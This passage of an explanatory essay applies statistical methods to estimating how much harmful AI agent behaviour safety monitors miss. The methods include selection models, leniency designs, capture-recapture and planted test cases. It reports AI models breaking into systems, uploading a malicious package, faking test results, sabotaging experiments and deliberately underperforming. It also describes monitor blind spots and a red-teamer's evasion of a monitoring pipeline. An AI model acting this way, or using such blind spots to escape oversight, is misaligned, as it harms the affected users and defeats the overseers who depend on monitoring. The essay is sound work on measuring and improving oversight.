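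In Heckman's two-step solution, the company first fits a probit model to all outputs to predict which ones reviewers read, and uses it to calculate λ for each reviewed output. It then regresses severity on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and a + bx predicts the severity of any output, reviewed or not. The first step requires records of the outputs that nobody reviewed, because the company can't estimate an output's chance of review without them.

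The correction does not always matter. When Heckman applied the method to a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44, he found that selection bias was important in estimates of how much they worked but found little evidence of it in estimates of their hourly wages.

The intercept, a, matters most for a miss rate because it sets the overall amount of harm, but it is also the hardest number to estimate. Heckman notes that if every case has the same chance of selection, an ordinary regression still gives the right slopes but the wrong intercept. A company could therefore correctly identify which features make an output more dangerous and still be far wrong about how many harmful outputs it has missed.

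### When reviewers give verdicts

If reviewers only say whether an output is harmful, the company can use a probit model with sample selection. It keeps both equations, but an output now counts as harmful when its latent severity is above zero, and u also has a standard deviation of 1. Each output then has one of three results:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reviewed and harmful | Φ₂(a + bx, c + dw; ρ) |
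| Reviewed and harmless | Φ(c + dw) − Φ₂(a + bx, c + dw; ρ) |
| Not reviewed | 1 − Φ(c + dw) |

Φ₂ is the chance that two normal variables with correlation ρ are both below the given values. The company finds the values of a, b, c, d and ρ that make its records most probable. It then estimates the base rate as the average of Φ(a + bx) over all outputs and uses that estimate to calculate recall.

Without recorded features, this model cannot distinguish World A from World C, even if reviewers read every flag. The unknowns are then just a, c and ρ. The flag rate determines c, but the count of harmful flags (50) is a single number and cannot determine both a and ρ.

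### A variable that affects review but not harm

The usual solution is to find a variable that affects whether an output is reviewed but is otherwise unrelated to whether it is harmful. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction because the variable is included in the equation for review but excluded from the equation for harm. If reviewers read more outputs for a reason unrelated to harm, any change in the share of those outputs that are harmful must come from how they were selected.

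Heckman's model can produce an estimate without an excluded variable. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that the model may then perform poorly, whether it is fitted by the two-step method or by maximum likelihood. The paper proposes alternatives that do not assume joint normality but require at least one recorded feature to be continuous. *Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a related model for counts needs no excluded variable, but the proof relies on the curved shape of the normal correction.

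That curve is a weak basis for estimating a monitor's misses. When the same features appear in both equations, the company can distinguish λ from the direct effect of those features only because λ is not a straight line. But λ is almost straight where review is rare. It is 3.28 for outputs with a 0.13% chance of review and 1.53 for those with a 16% chance. Halfway between them on the model's scale, λ is 2.37, while a straight line would give 2.40. The estimate of ρ would depend on that small difference, and a slight departure from the bell curve could easily change λ by more than that.

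### Possible variables in a monitoring pipeline

Reviewers' workload is one candidate, since busy reviewers read fewer outputs. But an organised attack would increase both workload and harm. Staff illness is less likely to be related to harm, though tired or hurried reviewers may also make more mistakes, which would change the recorded verdicts. Public holidays change both how people use the model and how many reviewers are at work.

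The company also learns little about stage one from reviewers' workload, because reviewers can choose only among outputs that stage one flagged. If busy reviewers in World A skip half of their 200 outputs at random, they confirm about 20 of 100 instead of 40 of 200. Both shares are 20%, so the company learns nothing about its misses. If they skip the outputs that look least suspicious, the company can learn something about the outputs that stage two discards, but still nothing about the unflagged ones. Random sampling of traffic, such as Anthropic's 25% sampling of some tool calls, has the same limitation. The sampling is unrelated to harm, but it changes only how many outputs the monitor reads, not how suspicious an output must be to get flagged.

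A randomly varied threshold is much better. The company randomly chooses which transcripts get a lower cut-off, so the choice cannot depend on harm. The cut-off could still become linked to harm afterwards if the monitor blocks outputs in real time, because users who face the lower cut-off will be blocked more often and may rephrase their requests or give up. Offline monitoring mostly avoids this problem because it happens after the action is over, though an investigation could still affect what the same user or agent does later. The company should also hide the cut-off from reviewers, who might otherwise take the extra flags less seriously.

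Randomly assigning transcripts to stricter or laxer monitors satisfies the exclusion restriction for the same reason, but two monitors may differ in more than strictness. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) sets out the standard assumption that all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. Anthropic's completion-only and prompt-and-completion monitors probably violate this assumption, because only the second receives the prompt. A company can check the assumption by comparing what two monitors flag on similar traffic. If the stricter monitor flags twice as many outputs but finds fewer harmful ones, and chance can't explain the difference, the two do not rank outputs in the same order. Using different cut-offs on one monitor's score avoids this problem.

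### What a lower threshold reveals

Suppose the company flags the top 1% of outputs as usual but lowers the cut-off for a random tenth of its traffic (100,000 outputs). Reviewers read all the extra flagged outputs. These outputs must bypass the later filters, or the company will learn only about the harm that those filters forward.

The table shows how many harmful outputs reviewers should find among the extra flags. It includes two versions of World C. In the first, the monitor's scores track all harm weakly, and in the second, the 900 faked test results get average scores.

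| Share flagged in the random tenth | Extra outputs to read | World A | World C, weak scores | World C, faked results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 3.0 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4.0 | 23 | 4.0 |

If the monitor's scores are weak, lowering the cut-off exposes the problem, because many harmful outputs score just below the old one. Lowering it does not uncover the faked results, which score far below even the lowest cut-off in the table. In that version of World C, the company finds what it would find in World A and has no reason to suspect that its recall is 5% rather than 50%.

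The extra flags do set an upper limit on recall. Four harmful outputs in a tenth of the traffic imply about 40 in all of it, so stage one flagged at most 50 of 90, or 56%. This limit depends on random assignment and accurate reviewers, but not on a bell curve. It is imprecise because a count that averages four will often be anywhere from one to eight. The reviewing would also be slow. At about 50 transcripts a week, the number Anthropic's researchers review by hand, reading 9,000 would take nearly three and a half years.

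*Hidden Tails* (2026) suggests collecting more outcomes where doing so would remove the most ambiguity about risk relative to its cost. Reviewers will usually find more harm per hour just below the cut-off than further down, but most of the ambiguity about recall may come from the 90% of outputs that remain unflagged even at the lowest cut-off in the table.

### Comparison with the range restriction correction

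Unlike Case 3, a selection model can allow for unrecorded reasons for review, because it estimates how strongly they are related to harm. The binary version also accepts yes-or-no verdicts, and it needs only the share of outputs flagged at each level of strictness, not numerical scores. This is useful for a monitor whose scores are nearly all zero or one, if the company can make it stricter without changing what it looks for.

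Recording the reasons for review is still better than modelling them. Schubert and colleagues simulated patients whom doctors tested partly because of information the prediction model didn't have. When they weighted the tested patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the model's inputs alone, the model still scored only 0.378 on untested patients, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Basing the weights on everything that had influenced testing raised the score to 0.638.

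Varying the threshold can also correct some of the error in a range restriction estimate. If the faked results in World C have the same spread of scores as harmless outputs, the normal model estimates recall at 41% from the usual flags alone, while true recall is 5.9%. Flagging the top 10% of a random tenth of traffic should turn up about 12 more harmful outputs. A selection model fitted to both flag rates then estimates recall at about 21%, which is closer but still more than three times the true value. The model uses one correlation for all harm, and it fills in everything below the lower cut-off with the same bell curve as Case 2.

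A third cut-off could reveal the error. *A Distribution Regression Approach to Censored Selection Models* (2025) explains that a variable with two values can be enough to identify a selection model, and that additional values make its exclusion restrictions testable. But the third cut-off has to be at a point where the model's prediction differs noticeably from what reviewers would find. If the company also flagged the top 2% of another random tenth, the fitted model would predict 2.7 extra harmful outputs and reviewers would find 2.2 on average, a difference too small to detect. If it flagged the top half of that tenth instead, the model would predict about 22 and reviewers would find about 49, but they would have to read 49,000 extra outputs.

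### Lenient and strict judges

Researchers who study bail have used differences between judges in place of a random threshold. Judges release some defendants before trial and jail others, and only those released can miss a court date or commit a new crime outside jail. In cities that assign cases to judges more or less at random, lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, so researchers can see what those defendants do. With AI monitors, by contrast, researchers learn more from a strict one, because it flags more outputs for people to review.

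Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea in a method called contraction, introduced in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and researchers want to know how an algorithm would do if it released 80. They have the algorithm rank the 90 by risk and remove the 10 riskiest. The judge released all of the remaining 80, so the researchers know what those defendants did and can compare the result with the results of judges who release 80%. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

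Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also used the assignment of cases to judges to evaluate an algorithm for bail decisions. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

An AI company could use contraction to choose between monitors. Suppose its strictest monitor flags 2,000 of 100,000 outputs and reviewers read all 2,000. The company can take the 1,000 of these that a new monitor scores as most suspicious and count how many are harmful. It can then compare that count with the number of harmful outputs among 1,000 that its usual monitor flagged in comparable traffic. Contraction only works within what the strictest monitor flagged, so it can't measure how many harmful outputs no monitor flagged.

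Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attempted something closer to estimating a miss rate. To measure discrimination, they needed the share of all defendants, including those whom judges had jailed, who would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. This share is equivalent to a monitor's base rate. They could have measured it directly if one judge had released everyone, but no judge had, so they plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%.

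They had 595,186 New York City cases and 268 judges, who released 73% of defendants overall. The table shows their estimates with three kinds of curve, along with the range that is possible without one:

| Method | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Local linear curve | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| No curve | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% |

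They also tested the curves on predicted misconduct, which they could calculate for every defendant from recorded characteristics. The extrapolated averages were close to the true averages. This makes the curves more credible but does not test whether they account for unrecorded differences between released and jailed defendants.

The exclusion restriction was plausible because bail judges make only one decision, which leaves them few other ways to affect what a defendant does before trial. Arnold and colleagues still called it "fundamentally untestable". They could test whether assignment looked random, and found no clear evidence that lenient and strict judges received different kinds of defendants.

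The method suits bail much better than monitoring. Several judges released a large share of defendants, so the curve needed only a short extension to reach 100%, whereas a monitor that flags 10% of outputs would need one from 10% to 100%. Misconduct was also common, so small errors mattered less. The straight line and the local linear curve differ by 0.8 percentage points for white defendants, which hardly matters when the answer is about a third, but in World A an error of that size would be 80 times the base rate. The share of flags that are harmful in World A falls from 0.5% when stage one flags the top 1% to 0.09% when it flags the top 10%, and a straight line through those two points gives an impossible share of about minus 4% at 100%.

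Human decision makers also add sampling error. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to these methods, warns that studies usually involve many decision makers, so each one's measured leniency is noisy. A monitor reads so many outputs that the company can measure its flag rate almost exactly, but the monitor may still find few harmful outputs.

### Treating consistent decisions as correct

Methods based on leniency learn from cases where decision makers disagree, but De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, used cases where experts agree. They argued that some cases have almost no chance of getting a label because every expert would make the same decision, and that weighting can't correct for cases that never appear in the data. If the experts are good, their agreement is evidence of the right answer.

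They studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables for each. The outcome, which the county recorded only for investigated cases, was whether authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. The researchers first trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. When the model predicted less than a 5% chance of investigation, they added the case to the training data as though the child had not been placed. They could then weight the remaining cases in the usual way.

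On the real data, this made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers rarely rejected a referral so consistently. The researchers also created partly artificial data in which consistently rejected cases really were low-risk. There, a model trained only on investigated cases did much worse on the expanded data, and testing it on investigated cases alone would not have revealed the problem.

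This approach can help a company train a monitor, but it can't measure the monitor's misses. If the company labelled every consistently unflagged output as harmless, it would be assuming the monitor missed nothing among them. In World C, all 900 faked results would count as harmless. Agreement among several monitors would be better evidence, but monitors built on similar models may overlook the same things. De-Arteaga and colleagues left for future work the case where experts agree because they share a bias.

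Experts can also judge the missing cases individually. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. The experts must guess what would have happened, so their answers are an imperfect substitute for the outcome. An AI company is usually in a better position because the unflagged transcript exists and a reviewer can read what the model did.

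## Estimating misses from a second monitor or a chance discovery

A second monitor can catch harmful outputs that the first one missed, and the overlap between their catches gives an estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

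Suppose monitors A and B run on the same outputs, and reviewers read everything that either one flags. A catches 40 harmful outputs and B catches 50, with 25 in common. A therefore caught half of the harmful outputs that B caught. If A also caught half of those that B missed, its recall is 50% and there are 80 harmful outputs. Together the monitors caught 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 of them, which leaves about 15 that neither caught.

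The calculation assumes that the monitors are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to catch a harmful output if A caught it. Suppose there are N harmful outputs and the monitors' recalls are a and b. A then catches aN, B catches bN and both catch abN, so:

A's catches × B's catches ÷ catches in common = aN × bN ÷ abN = N

Reviewing the outputs flagged by each monitor gives the ratio of the two monitors' recalls, as in cancer screening. Finding each monitor's recall separately also requires assuming that the monitors are independent.

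Even if the monitors are independent, small counts make the estimate imprecise. The statistician Chapman's version of the estimate, which corrects for small counts, gives (41 × 51) ÷ 26 − 1, or about 79, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67 to 92. The two monitors together could therefore have missed between about 2 and 27 harmful outputs.

The company must also recognise when both monitors have caught the same output, which can be hard if one flags single replies and the other flags whole sessions. Ecologists who identify animals by their DNA have a similar problem. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains, lab errors create "ghost" animals that nobody recaptures, which makes the estimated population too large.

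Two stages of one pipeline cannot serve as the two monitors. In World A, stage one flags 50 harmful outputs and stage two forwards 40 of them. Both stages caught those 40, so the formula gives a total of 50 × 40 ÷ 40 = 50 harmful outputs. That would mean stage one missed none, but it missed 50.

### When both monitors find the same cases easy

Suppose there are 200 harmful outputs, half of them blatant and half subtle. Each monitor has an 80% chance of catching a blatant one and a 10% chance of catching a subtle one, so each catches 90 outputs. Within each group the monitors are independent, so 64 blatant outputs and one subtle one are caught by both. The formula gives 90 × 90 ÷ 65, or about 125 harmful outputs. The company would conclude that about 10 harmful outputs had been missed by both monitors, when the actual number was 85.

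The monitors are not independent overall, because an output that A catches is probably blatant, so B is likely to catch it too. This raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. If the company could tell blatant outputs from subtle ones, it could apply the formula to each group and get the right total. However, its estimate for the subtle group would depend on a single shared catch.

The estimate omits harmful outputs that neither monitor can catch. Suppose a second monitor in World C catches 60 of the 100 stolen passwords, 30 of which stage one also caught, and none of the 900 faked test results. The formula gives 50 × 60 ÷ 30 = 100 harmful outputs, so the estimated stage-one recall is 50%, when the true figure is 5%.

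One way to allow for dependence is to assume a value for the odds ratio, which is the odds that B catches an output if A caught it, divided by the odds if A missed it. Independence means an odds ratio of 1. In general:

harmful outputs that both missed = odds ratio × caught only by A × caught only by B ÷ caught by both

In the first example, A alone caught 15, B alone caught 25 and both caught 25:

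| Odds ratio | Missed by both | All harmful outputs | A's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 80 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 95 | 42% |
| 5 | 75 | 140 | 29% |
| 10 | 150 | 215 | 19% |

The mixture of blatant and subtle outputs has an odds ratio of about 9, so the lower rows are plausible. The company cannot tell from the data which row is right. But if it is confident that the odds ratio is at least 1, it can conclude that A's recall is probably no higher than about 50%. A small overlap between monitors is therefore better evidence of low recall than a large overlap is of high recall.

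Language models' errors appear to be far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

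That figure concerns which mistake the models made, while capture-recapture depends on whether they fail on the same cases. In another test, closer to monitoring, the researchers had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with a person's. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this may come from the human ratings, since any mistake in them would appear as the same error in both models.

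*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that weak AI monitors make varied errors, but that monitors become more alike as they get good enough to use. Switching to another type of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

A company could also look for contradictions. A monitor that calls the same output safe or unsafe depending on how someone words the question must be wrong at least once. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share a consistent error, there is no contradiction to find.

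### What a third monitor can repair

With three monitors, the company can allow for some dependence between each pair. The usual tool is a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of each count (caught by A alone, by A and B but not C, and so on) as a sum of effects. Each monitor has an effect, and so does each pair that tends to catch the same outputs. The company has seven counts and wants the eighth, the number that all three missed:

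missed by all = caught by all × only A × only B × only C ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

This formula assumes that the odds ratio between A and B is the same among outputs that C missed as among those it caught. In the example of blatant and subtle outputs, a third monitor with the same abilities would leave 74 harmful outputs uncaught, and the formula estimates 29. This is much better than the two-monitor estimate of 10 out of 85, but it still leaves out more than half of the uncaught outputs. In World C, a third monitor that missed faked results would not help at all.

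Adding monitors never removes the need for an assumption of this kind. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) showed that models can fit the observed counts equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. Log-linear models usually set the most complex interaction to zero, an assumption the data cannot test. Analysts often drop simpler interactions too, to make the estimate more precise, but the estimate can be badly biased if those interactions are real. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommended giving no estimate when nobody can justify the assumption for the case at hand.

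### A different kind of evidence

A source that fails for different reasons can be more useful than another similar monitor. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this by trying to count all the actions AI agents took, including those missing from every log. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shut down the relays that carried two activity logs, so that both lost records at the same time. The third source was the final state of the environment, such as the files and database entries the agents left behind.

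In the main test, the 95% confidence interval based on the two activity logs contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54. When Theodoro treated the two logs as one source and compared them with the final state, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing faults, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

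The final state showed only about 60% of the actions, because agents had undone or overwritten the rest. It still worked because it showed almost the same share of the actions missing from both logs (59.6%) as of the other actions (60.4%).

Theodoro also simulated what happens when this condition fails. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time in one set of trials and 25% in another. The intervals were hardly wider than before, so an analyst would not have noticed the problem from the result. When the logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, the ordinary interval contained the true number only 56% of the time. A monitor's misses could also cluster, for example if many users copied one jailbreak that the monitor did not detect.

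An AI company could do the equivalent by pooling the flags from all its AI monitors and comparing them with other sources, such as complaints, damage reports or checks for missing files. These sources would find only some of the harm, but that is acceptable if they are as likely to find harm the monitors missed as harm the monitors caught.

### OpenAI's employee reports

According to GovAI, OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. The capture-recapture estimate of misses is therefore zero, and it would be zero however many transcripts the employees had flagged.

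The number of reports affects how much the match proves. If the monitor's recall is r, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is rⁿ. The 95% lower bound on recall is the value of r at which this chance is 5%. Catching 10 out of 10 cases gives a lower bound of 74%, and catching 59 out of 59 gives 95%.

These bounds assume that employees' reports are a random sample of all harmful transcripts. GovAI objected that the match is weak evidence of high recall if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there are 100 harmful transcripts, 40 of them obvious. The monitor flags all 40 and six of the other 60, and employees report 15 of the obvious ones. The monitor flagged all 15 reported transcripts, which seems to put its recall above 82%, but its true recall is 46%.

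The objection is plausible because employees mostly see an agent's results. They would probably notice a deleted file but not a slightly weakened experiment. OpenAI could partly answer the objection by sorting the reports according to how hard the behaviour was to notice, then showing that the monitor had also flagged the hardest cases.

The comparison would have been more informative if it had turned up a report that the monitor had not flagged. Even one would have proved that the monitor misses some harm, and staff could have investigated why.

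### Anthropic's search for security incidents

Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems allows a similar check. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. To work quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering files for METR, which evaluates AI models and was to investigate independently. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

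The first search had therefore found three of at least four incidents, a recall of at most 75%. Anthropic then ran its much wider two-stage scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

A scan that finds all four known incidents has a 95% lower bound on recall of only 47%, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. If recall were that low, the scan would have missed four or five more incidents, about half of the true total.

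Even this lower bound is too high, because the four incidents were not a random sample. Anthropic knew about them when it designed the wider scan. All four happened in evaluations built by the same company, and in each the model reached the internet through a misconfiguration. If they were so alike that any search that found one would find the rest, they count as a single test, and the lower bound falls to 5%. One incident consisted of four runs, so counting runs instead of incidents would turn four successes into seven and raise the bound to 65%. But those four runs were of the same evaluation against the same target, so counting them separately adds little evidence.

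The known incidents also provide little evidence about the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage dropped. That stage would have dropped any incident that left no sign of internet access in the transcript, however good Claude's second-stage review was. The scan is therefore better evidence that there were no more incidents like the first four than that there were no others at all.

Anthropic also tested part of its regular offline monitoring on the first three incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claims that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the incident with an unreleased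 research model, by contrast, the monitor flagged the transcript only when it could read the model's reasoning, which acknowledged the harm.

A monitor that reads the reasoning and one that does not would therefore fail on different cases, so running both should catch more than running either alone. But the two might not be independent. If each tended to catch what the other missed, they would overlap less than independent monitors would, and capture-recapture would overestimate the number of misses.

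### Harm that comes to light by itself

Breast screening programmes learn about some of the cancers they miss when those cancers later cause symptoms. A cancer diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, is called an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of these cancers in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

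Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for women screened without it. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

The count of interval cancers leaves out some misses. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the total found, including interval cancers, was about 8.0 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.7 in the standard group. Chance may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that some women in the standard group had undetected cancers that had not yet caused symptoms, or never would. If the standard group also had 8.0 cancers per 1,000, standard screening caught about 62% of them rather than 73.8%.

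Counting interval cancers can also overstate misses, because some develop after the screening. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. The cancer was not visible in 60.6% of cases and showed only minimal signs in 26.3%. The radiologists judged that the original readers had missed or misread it in the other 13.1%. Even that may be too high, because the radiologists knew that every woman had developed cancer. An investigator who reads a transcript after an agent has caused damage may likewise see warning signs that nobody could reasonably have acted on at the time.

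An AI company could borrow the trial's design by randomly assigning traffic to two monitors and comparing how much missed harm later came to light. The company would not need to know what share of misses comes to light, as long as the share was the same for both monitors. It would need many cases of missed harm, since the trial had roughly 175 interval cancers and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups still ran from 0.65 to 1.18.

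Some AI harms surface without a monitor. People notice when an agent deletes their jobs, and a company may notice a break-in. But the victim may not know which AI model was responsible, or that one was involved. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but Anthropic identified the incident by searching its own transcripts. Outsiders sometimes make the connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions researchers who said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites, though OpenAI may have known about them.

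Other harms may never surface. If an agent subtly sabotages a safety experiment, the outcome can look like an ordinary disappointing result. A model that deliberately does badly on a test looks less capable than it is. People discover faked test results only if the software later fails and someone traces the cause. A monitor matters most for these harms because nothing else is likely to reveal them. For the same reason, they will be the rarest among the misses a company discovers by chance.

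If a company knew that half of all deleted jobs led to a complaint, it could estimate how many deletions its monitor missed by doubling the number of complaints about them. This method doesn't work for sabotage that nobody ever notices, because there are no complaints and the estimate is always zero.

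## Testing a monitor with planted cases

A company that can't find the harmful transcripts its monitor misses can create its own and test the monitor on them. Because the company knows that every one of these planted cases is harmful, it can calculate the monitor's recall on them. If the monitor flags 45 of 50 planted cases, its recall on them is 90%. This works even for sabotage that nobody would notice, and the company doesn't have to wait for rare harm to occur.

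In the running example, a company that planted 100 typical harmful outputs could expect about 40 to reach reviewers in World A and four in World B. This difference would show which world the company is in, even though the reviewed flags look identical in both. The company could also estimate the total number of real harmful outputs by dividing the 40 that reviewers confirmed by the share of planted outputs that reached them. That gives about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 in World A and 40 ÷ 0.04 = 1,000 in World B.

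That calculation depends on the planted cases being typical. Recall on planted cases equals recall on real ones only if the two are alike in whatever the monitor responds to. Other differences, such as an invented project name when the monitor doesn't respond to names, don't affect the result. But if the planted cases are more blatant than real ones, or much shorter, the test will probably overestimate recall.

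A planted case can also be too easy to catch because it looks staged. A monitor might flag a transcript for its odd file names or stilted messages rather than for the harmful command. To check for this, the company can produce harmless transcripts by the same method and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags half of those too, its high recall on the harmful ones is weak evidence that it can detect real harm.

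Planted cases also can't show how well the monitor catches kinds of harm that nobody planted. In World C, where the monitor catches half of the stolen passwords and none of the faked test results, a test with passwords alone would put recall at 50%, ten times the true figure. But if someone thinks to plant 50 faked results, the monitor will flag none of them, and the company will learn at once that it misses this kind of harm. Neither the range restriction correction nor a second monitor with the same weakness could have shown this.

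### Anthropic's tests of stage one

In February 2026, Anthropic reported an early pilot test of the supervisor model that served as stage one for Claude Code. The test used four sets of planted cases. The largest had 187 synthetic trajectories that followed subtle attack scenarios, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulated the results of the agent's tool calls. Two sets used Control Arena, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of test environments. The institute supplied 37 simple attacks generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and research trainees at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied another 46. The last set had five real trajectories, chosen because they offered good opportunities for malicious action and then edited by hand.

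| Planted cases | Share flagged | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic trajectories, subtle attacks | 91% of 187 | 86% to 95% |
| Simple attacks from the UK institute | 100% of 37 | 91% to 100% |
| Attacks from the Apollo trainees | 98% of 46 | 88% to 100% |
| Edited real trajectories | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |

The intervals show how much the result might change if someone made more cases in the same way, but they don't account for any difference between those cases and real sabotage. The edited trajectories probably resemble real work most closely, but there are so few of them that the result is consistent with a recall of 50%.

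Even the interval for the largest set may be too narrow, because several trajectories can follow the same scenario. If the 187 trajectories came from only 20 scenarios, and the monitor caught either all versions of a scenario or none, the test would provide only as much information as about 20 independent cases. Catching 18 out of 20 gives an interval from 68% to 99%.

There are also reasons to expect real sabotage to be harder to spot. The models that helped make the synthetic cases were much older than Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose risks Anthropic was assessing. And whoever edited the five real trajectories did not test drafts on a monitor and keep improving them.

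Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a wider range of tests. The table gives some of the results for the prompt-and-completion monitor, before and after Anthropic let the monitor reason in writing. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out a harmful side task while doing an ordinary job. MonitorBench and Minimal-LinuxBench are other benchmarks.

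| Test cases | Flagged without written reasoning | Flagged with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts by agents with extended thinking | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 runs in which the side task succeeded | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 cases run three times each | 90% | 87% |
| Transcripts that people made in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
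| Real internal transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

Writing out its reasoning helped the monitor on most of the synthetic tests, but it also led the monitor to flag about three times as much ordinary traffic. On the seven real transcripts, the monitor caught five, one fewer than before. A difference of one case could easily be chance, and the interval for the catch rate runs from 29% to 96%. Still, anyone who looked only at the synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour would have expected the monitor to catch all seven.

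The real transcripts could make recall look too high. Anthropic had often learned of them independently of the monitoring pipeline, but apparently not always, and the monitor had already caught any that the pipeline found.

The completion-only monitor did worst on synthetic stretches of reasoning, flagging 72% of them. Some of its misses were cases where the model considered a misaligned action and then rejected it. Anthropic wanted these flagged when the signal was clear, so they were misses by its standard. A company that wanted its reviewers to see only completed actions would have reported a higher recall for the same monitor.

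Recall also depends on how hard someone tries to avoid detection. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the pipeline, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used their best strategy. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the system's weaknesses competently unless its prompt described them. If that is right, near-zero recall is not a good estimate for the model's ordinary misbehaviour, though it would apply to a model that had somehow learned the strategy.

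Anthropic later replayed three real security incidents through newer offline monitors, which missed one despite high recall on synthetic cases.

### What the second stage loses

Anthropic's February tests left out the filter that runs after the supervisor, so nobody could tell how many of the 187 synthetic trajectories would have reached a researcher.

By April the company had run one small test. It injected the five transcripts from its internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. The 95% confidence interval for four out of five is 28% to over 99%, so the second stage's detection rate remains very uncertain. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filters behind the completion-only monitor.

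Planting five cases in one day may also have affected the result. Researchers see only about four summaries a day from the second stage. If that number is a firm limit, there were roughly four places for five planted cases, and the one researchers didn't see might have reached them on another day. A company with limits like this should plant its cases a few at a time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers further tests of the company's offline monitors. According to Zvi, the first stage was mostly excellent. The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but lost most of the true positives in two cases.

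A cut of that size removes about 99.5% of false alarms. In World A, stage one flags 50 harmful outputs and 9,950 harmless ones, so about 54 of the harmless ones would remain. Suppose the filter also removes 60% of the harmful outputs, leaving 20. Reviewers would then receive 74 outputs, of which 27% are harmful, compared with 20% in the original example. The pipeline would look better to them, but its end-to-end recall would have fallen from 40% to 20%.

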